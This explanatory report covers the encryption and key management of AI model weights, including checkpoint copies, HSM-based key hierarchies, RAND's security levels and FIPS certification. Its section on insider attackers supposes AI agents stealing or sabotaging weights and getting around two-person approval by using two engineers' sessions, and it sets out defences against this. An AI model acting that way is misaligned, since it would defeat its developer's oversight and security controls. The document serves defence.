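# Encryption and Key Management for AI Model Weights in Storage and in Transit

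## What model weights are, where copies lie and what encryption can protect

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. In a large language model, they form huge matrices. The model converts the user's text into numbers and passes them through these matrices layer by layer. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the model's architecture (the plan of which matrix goes where) can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and usage rules. Encryption makes a copied file unreadable to anyone without the key. Key management involves making the keys, storing them, and deciding which people and machines can use them.

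A thief would target the weights rather than the code or training data because, according to RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, the weights combine everything expensive about training: the computing power, the data and the algorithmic improvements. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These prices are from 2024, but the gap between the costs of training a model and running a stolen one doesn't depend on them.

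### A running example: one trillion parameters

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the weights used to serve users of a one-trillion-parameter model total 2 TB, which fits on a consumer solid-state drive.

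Training needs more. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, from which a crashed run can resume, and it holds several numbers for every parameter. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, give the usual count. The 16-bit weights do the fast arithmetic. A 32-bit master copy sits beside them, because in 16 bits very small values would vanish. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps two more 32-bit values per parameter, which track recent adjustments. That makes

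2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter,

and a checkpoint of 14 TB. *FastPersist* (2024) arrives at the same factor of 14, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is 14 bytes each to the digit. Note that the checkpoint contains the model twice, once in each precision. The other 8 TB are useful to someone who wants to continue the training and dead weight to someone who only wants to run the model.

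Training spreads the model over many graphics processors (GPUs), and each writes its own piece of the 14 TB checkpoint, called a shard. The example assumes 1,000 shards of 14 GB. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) measured slightly less on much smaller models, with checkpoints for 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters all working out at 10 to 12 GB per GPU. Real checkpoints are also less tidy than the example. The 13-billion-parameter model in that study produced 204 files. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), training systems typically shard only the optimizer's values and put the weights into one consolidated file, which keeps the model ready to run at any time but is also more convenient for a thief.

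### Following the copies from training to serving

During training, the live weights sit in GPU memory, which loses its contents when a machine fails. Maurya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, where 16,000 GPUs ran for 54 days and something failed every 2.8 hours. Developers therefore save checkpoints often, and they keep many of them so they can return to an older one if training becomes unstable. Twenty checkpoints of the example model take up 280 TB.

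A checkpoint passes through several places before it reaches the storage system. In the design of Han and colleagues, each machine keeps compressed recent updates in its main memory and copies them to the memory of a neighbouring machine in the same rack. Full checkpoints go to remote storage less often. An update isn't a model on its own, but adding it to the last full checkpoint produces the newest checkpoint. The system of Maurya and colleagues also copies the training state from the GPUs into main memory, then writes it to shared storage.

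*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes storage practice at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which uses local disks for debugging and distributed file systems or network storage for serious training runs. Object stores, which cloud providers rent out, are common elsewhere.

Checkpoints are also loaded on machines other than the ones that produced them. Evaluation teams use separate machines to test the model, and post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, runs on a different and usually smaller set of GPUs. Each change of machines requires dividing the checkpoint into shards differently, which engineers call resharding. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases of resharding to resume pre-training, 13,080 between training stages and 19,844 for evaluation, or about 190 a day in total on one company's platform. ByteDance's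 older method was to run a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new copy. Each copy fitted only one arrangement of machines, so copies tended to accumulate. *ByteCheckpoint* instead rearranges the data during loading, which was meant to save time but also improves security by leaving fewer copies in storage.

Weights move far more often during reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and learns from the results. One group of GPUs trains the model, another runs it to generate attempts, and the second group needs the new weights after each update. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports sending about 260 GB to six inference engines (running copies of the model) after every training step, so a thousand-step run would involve six thousand deliveries. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports updating trillion-parameter models, the scale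 of the running example, in 1.3 seconds, with network cards writing directly into the memory of the receiving GPUs.

Whether such a transfer leaves extra copies behind depends on the design. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends weights from GPU to GPU without passing them through main memory or object storage. In *RLBoost* (2025), every training node puts the full weights into a buffer in its main memory. When they are ready, the inference machines fetch the weights from these buffers, each of which also needs protection.

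To prepare a model for serving, engineers take the finished 16-bit weights, discard the optimizer's values, and convert the rest to the file layout that the inference software expects. They often also round the numbers to 8 bits, which would shrink the example to 1 TB. They put the resulting files in a storage bucket, and each serving replica (one complete running copy of the model) loads them from there. By then, an unencrypted original has usually been in the developer's own storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an original left there after the serving copy is encrypted may be an easier target for thieves, and so may insecure backups.

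Some copies leave the developer's premises. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting weights, said in her talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back.

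### The cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to turn readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext and to turn it back. The standard algorithm is AES, with a key of up to 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Trying every 256-bit key is infeasible. The ciphertext is about as long as the plaintext, so an encrypted checkpoint still takes up 14 TB.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Key pairs are also used for digital signatures. The holder signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Public-key operations are far too slow for terabytes of data, so in practice two machines use them to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt the data with AES.

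Encrypted weights also need protection against tampering. In several common encryption modes, an attacker who doesn't know the key can flip a bit of the plaintext by flipping the matching bit of the ciphertext. This is dangerous for model weights because a model with a few altered numbers will usually still run. Authenticated encryption, most often AES-GCM, adds a short tag that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext. If anything has changed, the tag no longer matches and the software rejects the file.

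A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the weights. A key encryption key (KEK) encrypts, or wraps, other keys. In envelope encryption, a DEK encrypts a shard, a KEK wraps the DEK, and the wrapped DEK is stored beside the shard, where it's useless to anyone without the KEK. Large systems stack several layers of such keys under a single root key.

The KEK should be stored somewhere safer than a disk. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and wraps and unwraps other keys internally, so a caller gets the result but never the module's own key. A key management service (KMS) offers the same functions over a network, usually with HSMs behind it, and checks each request against an access policy. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a person or program then needs authorization under the policy, rather than knowledge of the key, to decrypt the weights. This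 is mostly an improvement, because the service can refuse, log and revoke requests, which nobody can do with a key that has already leaked. But it also makes the right to edit the policy about as valuable as the key.

Two further tools help control which machine receives the key and who can read it there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the operating system, and therefore the machine's operator, cannot read its memory. Attestation is a statement, signed by that hardware, that identifies the hardware and the code it has loaded. A KMS can require an attestation before it unwraps a DEK, and then encrypt the DEK so that only that TEE can decrypt it.

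### At rest, in transit, in use

Security engineers sort data into three states, because a different protection applies to each. Data at rest is stored on a disk, on a tape or in a storage bucket, and encrypting the files protects it. Data in transit moves over a network, and an encrypted connection protects it only between the connection's two endpoints. Data in use is in the memory of a machine that is computing with it. Ordinary encryption offers little protection there, because the processor needs a weight's actual value to multiply by it. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

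Sorted this way, the copies of the example model look as follows.

| Where the copy is | Size in the running example | State |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory during training | 14 TB or more across the cluster | In use |
| Main memory of a training machine or its neighbour | Up to 14 TB across the cluster | Idle, but as readable as data in use |
| Checkpoint storage | 14 TB per saved version | At rest |
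| Resharded copies for later stages | Up to 14 TB each | At rest |
| Evaluation machines | 2 TB per job | In use, often with a copy on local disk |
| Updates during reinforcement learning | 2 TB per replica per update | In transit |
| Main-memory buffers for those updates | 2 TB per training machine that has one | Idle, but as readable as data in use |
| Storage for serving | 2 TB per site | At rest |
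| Serving replicas | 2 TB each | In use |
| Customer or government sites | 2 TB or more | At rest and in use |
| Backups, laptops, forgotten originals | Anything up to 14 TB each | At rest |

The buffers in main memory don't fit the scheme well. They look like data at rest because nothing is computing with them, but neither disk encryption nor an encrypted connection protects them. Someone who checks only the storage system and the network will miss them.

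### From terabytes to a few keys

Suppose each of the 1,000 shards has its own 32-byte DEK. The DEKs total 32 kilobytes, and a single 32-byte KEK can wrap them all. Instead of guarding 14 TB everywhere a copy is stored, the developer can concentrate on guarding a few small keys and the machines allowed to use them. The ciphertext can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage, under weaker protection than the machines that decrypt it.

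Encrypting model weights makes their secrecy depend on a key that fits on a slip of paper and is easier to steal than terabytes of data. Sending 2 TB over a line of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to notice or block. A thief with the key still needs the ciphertext, but a leaked key removes the protection from every copy it covers, including copies stolen years ago. Much of the effort therefore goes into hardware designed to keep keys from leaving it.

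Encryption does not protect weights from someone who controls a machine that is allowed to decrypt them. For example, an engineer's account may be allowed to load checkpoints for evaluation. The KMS receives an authorized request and unwraps the keys, the software decrypts the shards, and the engineer, or an intruder using the account, can copy 2 TB of plaintext without breaking any cipher. A TEE reduces this risk by shrinking the set of people and programs that have such control, as far as its isolation holds.

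Encryption also does not protect a copy that nobody encrypted. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways to bypass a security system, and notes that weights can be stolen from such a copy even when the rest of the security is comprehensive. An attacker could steal the example model from a single unencrypted 2 TB file forgotten on an evaluation server.

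## Deciding which attackers the encryption must stop

An instruction to encrypt the weights is too vague to build from or audit. A general AI security guide from RAND, for example, tells developers to encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel. A developer who encrypts all 1,000 shards of the example model meets the encryption requirement whether the KEK is in a file on the same storage server or in an HSM. These two setups stop different attackers, so the developer has to list the attackers before choosing a setup.

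The important difference between attackers is what they can reach: only the ciphertext, an authorization that the KMS accepts, or the memory of a machine that has already decrypted the weights. In the table below, "protected key release" means that the KMS also requires an attestation from the receiving machine, a second person's approval, or both.

| Attacker | Encryption at rest | Encryption in transit | Protected key release |
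|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of drives or backups | Stops the theft if the key is elsewhere | No effect | Not needed |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Works only if the account can't decrypt | No effect | Keeps keys off the intruder's own machine |
| Storage administrator | Works if encryption happens before upload | No effect | Not needed if the account has no key rights |
| Cloud operator | Protects stored copies if the operator can't use the keys | Protects the links, not the machines | Helps as far as the TEE's isolation holds |
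| Employee with weight access | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the approved code can't output the weights |
| State with physical access | Protects drives that are switched off | Protects tapped cables | Unreliable against attacks on the hardware |
| AI agents in the developer's network | Works only if their accounts can't decrypt | No effect | As for an employee |

The table omits attackers who copy a model through its answers because they never touch the file. Encryption does nothing against them, although the RAND guide lists model extraction among the threats its control mitigates.

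### Attackers who reach only the ciphertext

An attacker who steals drives or backup tapes is the easiest to stop. Encryption fails against this attacker only if the key is stolen along with the data, for example because a nightly server backup includes the file containing the key-encryption key (KEK). Keys therefore need their own backups on separate systems.

A storage administrator has lasting, legitimate access to every shard, so protection against this attacker depends on where the encryption takes place. Many storage services encrypt files on arrival and decrypt them for anyone with read permission, which an administrator can grant. This protects the weights if someone steals a drive, but not from the administrator. If the training machines encrypt the shards before uploading them, and the administrator's account has no rights in the KMS, the administrator sees only ciphertext. Encrypting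 before upload also limits the damage from a badly configured storage bucket. The real incidents that RAND collected in 2024 include one in which Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, the size of nearly three full checkpoints of the example model. Encryption alone does not prevent an administrator from deleting shards or replacing a new checkpoint with an older genuine one.

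### Attackers who can get a key released

An outsider with stolen credentials has the same access as the authorized user they belong to. RAND cites a scan of every package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python code, which found 57 live keys to Amazon's cloud. It also lists the breach of LastPass, a password manager, in which attackers exploited outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

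If a stolen employee account can read the storage but can't use the KMS, encryption at rest still protects the weights. If the account can do both, the intruder can get the DEKs just as the employee would. Protected key release makes this harder because the intruder's laptop can't produce the right attestation. The intruder then has to work through one of the developer's approved machines, where the developer can monitor the intruder's activity and limit what leaves.

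An employee who needs the weights for their job legitimately passes all of these checks. Encryption in transit doesn't stop them either, because they are at one end of the connection. Protected key release helps only if the approved machine runs code that uses the weights without exposing them, such as an inference server that takes in text and returns text. But according to RAND, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives users full access to the weights.

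For such work, RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave the machine. In one of its examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. RAND advises assuming that a thief would settle for a copy rounded to 4 bits per parameter, which is 500 GB for the example model. Removing that copy would take about 42 years through one account but ten months through all 50, so these quotas do little against an intruder who controls many accounts. RAND also proposes capping total output at, for instance, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. If the cap were based on the size of the 4-bit copy, removing it would take 100 years even through all 50 accounts, but an equal share for each researcher would be only about 8 MB a month.

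AI agents, which write code and operate computers with little supervision, are a newer kind of insider. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers theft and sabotage by models in its provisions on insider threats. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to it. They expect defences against states to counter much of this threat.

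An agent usually does not need a key, because an inference server decrypts the weights of the agent's model and the agent only exchanges text with that server. If agents' accounts are not allowed to unwrap DEKs, encryption at rest prevents an agent that finds the shards from reading the weights. An agent that writes training or inference code is harder to guard against, because its code later runs on machines where the weights are in plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves that hold the weights, and admitting only tested and signed code to those enclaves.

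Agents could also undermine rules that require two people to make a change. An agent with access to two engineers' sessions could propose a change and approve it within seconds. RAND's fourth security level requires a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving changes to code that handles the weights. RAND intended the delay for human intruders using several employees' devices, but it would give people the same chance to notice an agent.

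### Attackers who control the decrypting machine

A cloud operator owns the drives, the network and the machines that run the model, and anyone who breaks into the operator may gain the same access. If the operator can't use the keys, encryption at rest protects the stored copies. Once the model is running, the weights are in the memory of the operator's machines, and only a TEE can keep the operator from reading them. If the operator also runs the KMS and checks the attestations, the developer is relying on the operator to withhold the keys from itself.

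A state with physical access can attack the hardware. RAND describes techniques such as recovering keys from memory chips, using a laser to cause chip errors that the attacker can exploit, and picking up keys from a computer's electromagnetic emissions or even its sound. These techniques target a key or a weight inside a device that has to use it, without breaking AES.

In 2024 RAND noted that the trusted execution environments in GPUs had no protection against physical attacks, and in 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found that commercial suppliers exclude such attacks from their threat models. A developer facing an attacker with physical access can rely on encryption to protect switched-off drives and data moving through cables, but has to protect running machines by other means, starting with the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites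 with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by capability and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system can likely withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND requires for encryption and keys |
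|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | 256-bit encryption in storage, all keys in a key management system, authentication before decryption, no plaintext weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights and keys on dedicated machines, shared with no other organisation and no less secure application |
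| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Decryption in a TEE, under a key that the TEE generates and never gives out |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key, and storage on a completely isolated network |

The key length stops rising at SL2. Trying every 128-bit key is already infeasible, so the longer key adds little more than a safety margin. Moving keys out of plaintext files improves security more at SL2. But SL2's threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

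SL3 adds insiders to the attackers that must be stopped, mostly by restricting who can access the weights. RAND would allow 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. It would also require several people to approve sensitive actions. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

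The SL4 rule is hard to apply literally to a model with many replicas. If a key exists only inside one TEE, no other TEE can decrypt the same file, so each replica of the example model would need its own 2 TB of ciphertext. A developer could instead have an HSM wrap one DEK separately for each verified TEE. This would serve the rule's purpose but violate its wording, so an auditor should expect a dispute over whether it complies.

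At SL5, RAND rules out any system for retrieving keys because an attacker could use it too, so a developer who loses the key loses the model. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at this level as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

The upper security levels rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the strongest attackers ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough to thinking nothing would seriously hinder those attackers.

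On this scale, stopping the drive thief requires SL2, and stopping the outsider with stolen credentials requires SL2 or SL3, depending on how determined the outsider is. Storage administrators, employees and a rogue employee of the cloud operator all require SL3. A cloud operator working with a capable state requires SL4 or above. RAND's categories describe human attackers, so choosing a level for AI agents is a judgement call. SL3 is the natural minimum because agents are insiders, and a model that is very good at hacking may require a higher level.

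### The SL3 controls of August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a work plan for reaching the middle level, with 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for a developer to put in place step by step within six to twelve months. The plan addresses the same attackers as in 2024, organized criminals and insiders.

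RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. RAND's summary doesn't itemise the 262, but in NIST's catalogue four controls deal directly with encryption and keys:

- SC-8 protects data in transmission.
- SC-12 covers how an organisation generates, distributes, stores and destroys keys.
- SC-13 covers the choice of cryptography.
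- SC-28 protects data at rest.

These controls are the first to check in any framework built on SP 800-53, including the draft SL5 standard. But an auditor can learn little from their labels, because NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in. SC-12, for example, has a blank for the key management requirements. A developer could fill it with "keys in an HSM, released only to attested machines" or with something much weaker, so an auditor has to read what the developer wrote.

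### What official rules and standards require

RAND describes its 2024 benchmarks for the security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Official bodies have published their own requirements. In 2024 the American agencies NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on deploying AI systems. In 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 033, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*, a specification for the designers of such platforms. The table lists these alongside the EU Code and the draft SL5 standard from a non-profit task force.

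| Document | Encryption | Keys | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CISA, 2024 | Weights encrypted at rest | In an HSM | Guidance |
| *Code of Practice*, July 2025 | At least 256-bit, in transport and storage, "as appropriate" | On a Trusted Platform Module | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law |
| ETSI, May 2026 | Separate requirements for data in transit and at rest | A unique hardware key in the host and in the AI accelerator, in the example architecture | Voluntary specification |
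| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Weights decrypted only inside the accelerator; two encryptors in series between sites | Secure key storage in the accelerator; dual authorization for critical operations | Draft |

Signatories to the EU Code undertake to keep unreleased model parameters "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" weakens "always", and a developer could use it to justify exempting some copies. The next provision is stricter in practice, because it allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An evaluation job that unpacks the 2 TB of example weights onto a local disk would break this rule, even if the original was well encrypted. The Code also calls for a secure registry of every device and location where parameters are stored, which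 is the best defence against forgotten copies.

The Code's choice of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is odd. A TPM is a small security chip that belongs to one machine. It suits a key that unlocks that machine's disk, but the KEK for the example model has to serve training clusters, evaluation servers and replicas at several sites, which calls for an HSM. The two can be combined, with the HSM holding the KEK and each machine's TPM holding a key that identifies the machine. A developer who uses only an HSM can cite the Code's recitals, which are favourable to alternative methods that achieve equal or better security more efficiently.

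None of the four documents is binding in itself. A customer can make the ETSI specification or the American guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The EU Code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Article 55 of the Act binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, whether or not they sign the Code, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act allows fines against these providers only from August 2026, which has left little time for enforcement.

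## Building a key hierarchy on hardware security modules

Developers usually meet requirements like RAND's by building a tree of keys, with a root key in an HSM, a few KEKs under it, and many DEKs under each KEK. Anyone who can use a key can decrypt everything below it, so the keys near the top need the strongest protection and the fewest users.

### How an HSM handles a key

An HSM is a small computer in a hardened case, either an expansion card for a server or a separate appliance on the network. It has its own processor, memory and random number generator. When an administrator requests a new KEK, the HSM generates 32 random bytes, stores them internally and returns a handle, a label for use in later commands. To wrap a DEK, a training machine sends the HSM the DEK and the handle, and the HSM returns the wrapped DEK. The KEK never leaves the case, provided the administrator marked it as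 non-exportable when creating it.

*Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post by Ryan Hurst on his blog Unmitigated Risk, describes what can happen to a key without this restriction. The hacking group Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key from an engineering environment it had compromised. The key had leaked there from an isolated signing environment. With that one key, the group forged login tokens and broke into customers' email accounts. Hurst thinks a non-exportable key in hardware would be much harder to steal this way.

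An HSM's case protects the keys from someone who has physical possession of the device. Depending on the HSM model, sensors detect opened covers, drilling, or abnormal temperature and voltage. The HSM then erases its keys, so a thief who opens it should find none. A false alarm also erases the keys, so a developer needs a second HSM with the same root key to avoid losing the weights.

An HSM's protection against remote attackers depends heavily on which commands it accepts. Entrust's *nShield Support for Cryptographic Algorithms* describes three modes for nShield HSMs, which are an unrestricted mode, a mode for Level 3 of the American standard FIPS 140, and a mode for Common Criteria, another certification scheme. Neither certified mode allows private keys to be imported. The unrestricted mode is for customers who want hardware protection without full compliance. An auditor therefore needs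 to check which mode an nShield is in.

### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

Few buyers can test an HSM themselves, so most rely on certification. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's current standard for cryptographic modules, which include software libraries as well as HSMs. Independent accredited laboratories test each module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), which the agency runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reviews the results and issues the certificates. According to the Federal Register (2019), the requirements come from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. ISO (2025) has since published a newer edition, so a supplier who claims to comply with "ISO/IEC 19790" should say which one.

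The standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), covers eleven areas, including authentication, physical security, key management, and self-tests. A module gets a level from 1 to 4 in each area that applies to it, and its overall level is the lowest of these. The table below follows a summary of FIPS 140-3 by the testing company atsec (2019), except for physical protection at Level 4, which follows a summary of the older FIPS 140-2 by the HSM manufacturer Utimaco (2021).

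| Level | Physical protection | Who may operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Separate roles, but no proof of identity |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Operators who prove their role or identity |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; response to tampering at covers and doors | Operators who prove their individual identity |
| 4 | An envelope that detects and responds to tampering; protection against abnormal operating conditions | Operators who prove their identity with more than one factor |

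Level 3 is reasonable for an HSM that holds a KEK in the developer's own guarded building. Level 4 makes more sense for an HSM in someone else's building, such as a customer site with its own 2 TB copy of the example model.

Software can reach Level 1, because physical security does not apply to it. The Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs in the Go language, has a Level 1 certificate. A typical key hierarchy keeps the KEK in a Level 3 HSM and the DEK in a Level 1 library that encrypts the shards on the training machine, so the plaintext DEK has only Level 1 protection while in use. In a caveat to the Go certificate, NIST gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. This includes a DEK from an HSM, so the evidence for that key's strength has to come from the HSM.

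A FIPS certificate applies to one version of the module in one configuration. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that the certificate does not cover access control around the module, the policy for using keys, the people with operator cards, or the creation of the first keys. It also mentions a certified YubiKey, a small login device, that was weaker than the consumer version because of a flaw in its FIPS self-tests. It cites a sales engineer's claim that over 90 percent of one manufacturer's customers for FIPS-enabled HSMs run them with FIPS mode off. This is hearsay, but an auditor can easily check the setting on a particular device.

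The cryptography in an HSM is less likely to fail than the ordinary code around it, which reads incoming commands and checks firmware updates. In Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, Hurst gives the example of U-Boot, a program that starts up many embedded devices, including several certified modules. Researchers at Binarly, a security company that Hurst advises, found vulnerabilities in the U-Boot code that reads and verifies firmware. Customers usually can't tell whether their HSM has such a flaw, because manufacturers almost never publish HSM firmware and often encrypt it.

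Certification can also delay fixes. Of 415 validated modules that Hurst examined, 324 (78 percent) had no recorded public update since their validation, though this doesn't show how many needed one. Peter Hesse, commenting on Hurst's essay, writes that a manufacturer that changes the code must get a new validation, which is expensive and takes a year or more. A developer can limit the danger from unpatched flaws by letting only one small, well-guarded service communicate with the HSM, so that an intruder elsewhere on the network can't send it malformed commands.

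### The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

Many HSMs in service have certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST was due to move all of these certificates to its "Historical" list on 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published that day, sets out the consequences for buyers. Historical status does not mean that anyone has broken the modules. NIST tells federal agencies not to include historical modules in new purchases. Agencies may decide, after assessing the risk, to keep using the ones they have, but NIST's transition rules allow this only in existing systems. Certificates under FIPS 140-3 stay active for five years.

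Replacements have been slow to arrive. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reported 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. FedRAMP lets a supplier whose new module is still in the queue either switch to it before it has a certificate or stay with the historical one, but the supplier must record either choice as a risk.

Some products have completed the move to FIPS 140-3. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports a Level 3 certificate for a US-made HSM line. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records across hardware and software in December 2026. Validation delays affect software too. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.5 in April 2025, but the certificate for its validated module followed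 about 19 months later. Suppliers then had to build that module into their products.

FIPS 140-3 binds federal agencies and, through them, their suppliers, but not other AI developers. A developer that wants to run a model for an agency should check that both its encryption library and its HSM are validated, because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as plaintext. For other developers, an HSM with a historical Level 3 certificate protects a KEK as well as it did before the deadline. New HSMs should have a FIPS 140-3 certificate, since the keys in them may be needed for many years.

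### Envelope encryption step by step

Suppose a training machine has to save a shard S of the example model, and the HSM already contains a KEK called K. The machine proceeds as follows:

1. It generates a DEK, D, which consists of 32 random bytes.
2. It encrypts the shard in its own memory: C = Encrypt(D, S). The ciphertext C is about as large as the shard, 14 GB.
3. It sends D to the KMS over an encrypted connection. The KMS checks that the machine is allowed to wrap keys under K, and the HSM computes W = Wrap(K, D).
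4. It stores C and W together, along with the name of K and a label that identifies the model, checkpoint and shard.
5. It overwrites D in its memory.

To load the shard, a machine reverses the process:

1. It reads C, W, the label and the name of K from storage.
2. It sends W to the KMS, which checks that the machine is allowed to unwrap keys under K.
3. The HSM computes D = Unwrap(K, W), and the KMS returns D over the encrypted connection.
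4. The machine computes S = Decrypt(D, C) and rejects the shard if the ciphertext has changed.
5. It overwrites D.

Many KMSs offer a single call that generates a DEK and returns it in both plaintext and wrapped form, which combines steps 1 and 3 of saving. The quality of the DEKs then depends on the HSM's random number generator rather than on those of 1,000 training machines, where a faulty generator could easily go unnoticed.

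Overwriting D is the easiest step to get wrong. In languages such as Python, copies of a key can remain in memory where the program can't reach them. The operating system may also write parts of memory to disk, either to free up space (swapping) or in a crash dump. Developers should turn off both on machines that handle DEKs, or at least encrypt the data written to disk.

### Why the weights do not pass through the HSM

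Encrypting the shards inside the HSM would be too slow, although it would mean that no DEK ever had to leave the HSM. At an assumed 1 GB per second, one HSM would take about 3.9 hours to encrypt a 14 TB checkpoint. Meta's Llama 3 run had one failure every 2.8 hours, and at that rate training would often crash before the checkpoint was complete.

The wrapped keys take up very little space. AES key wrap, a standard method that the nShield supports in a padded version, turns a 32-byte key into 40 bytes, so the wrapped DEKs of all 1,000 shards total 40 kB.

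The assumed 1 GB per second is also optimistic for hardware designed to handle keys and signatures. Manufacturers usually state an HSM's speed in operations per second on small inputs, which can't be converted directly into a rate for large files. Amazon's KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes in a direct encryption request, so encrypting one checkpoint this way would take 3.4 billion requests, or about four days even at 10,000 requests per second.

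Envelope encryption lets the training processes encrypt a checkpoint in parallel. If each process encrypts its own 14 GB shard at 1 GB per second, the whole checkpoint is encrypted in 14 seconds. The drawback is that 1,000 DEKs are outside the HSM during that time.

### One key per shard, per checkpoint or per model

The developer can give each shard its own DEK or share one DEK across multiple shards. For 20 saved checkpoints of the example model, the options compare as follows.

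| One DEK for each | Data exposed by one leaked DEK | KMS calls to save all 20 | KMS calls to load one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard | 14 GB | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Checkpoint | 14 TB | 20 | 1 |
| Model | 280 TB and all later checkpoints | 1 | 1 |

A single shard contains the data for about a billion of the model's trillion parameters, which is of little use to a thief. The low call counts for larger units assume that one coordinating process obtains the DEK and passes it to the other 999. If one DEK covers the whole checkpoint, every process then has that key in memory, and a leak from any of them exposes all 14 TB. If each process instead requests the DEK from the KMS, loading takes 1,000 calls under all three options.

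The number of KMS calls is rarely a good reason to choose larger units. ByteDance's platform resharded checkpoints about 190 times a day. If each checkpoint had 1,000 shards with separate DEKs, the KMS would receive 190,000 unwrap requests a day, or slightly more than two per second on average. Peaks, such as when a whole fleet of replicas starts at once, are harder to handle and may require caching.

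If the training software writes the weights to one consolidated file instead of separate shards, using one DEK per file means that a single key would open the complete 2 TB model. The developer should divide such a file into pieces and encrypt each piece under its own DEK.

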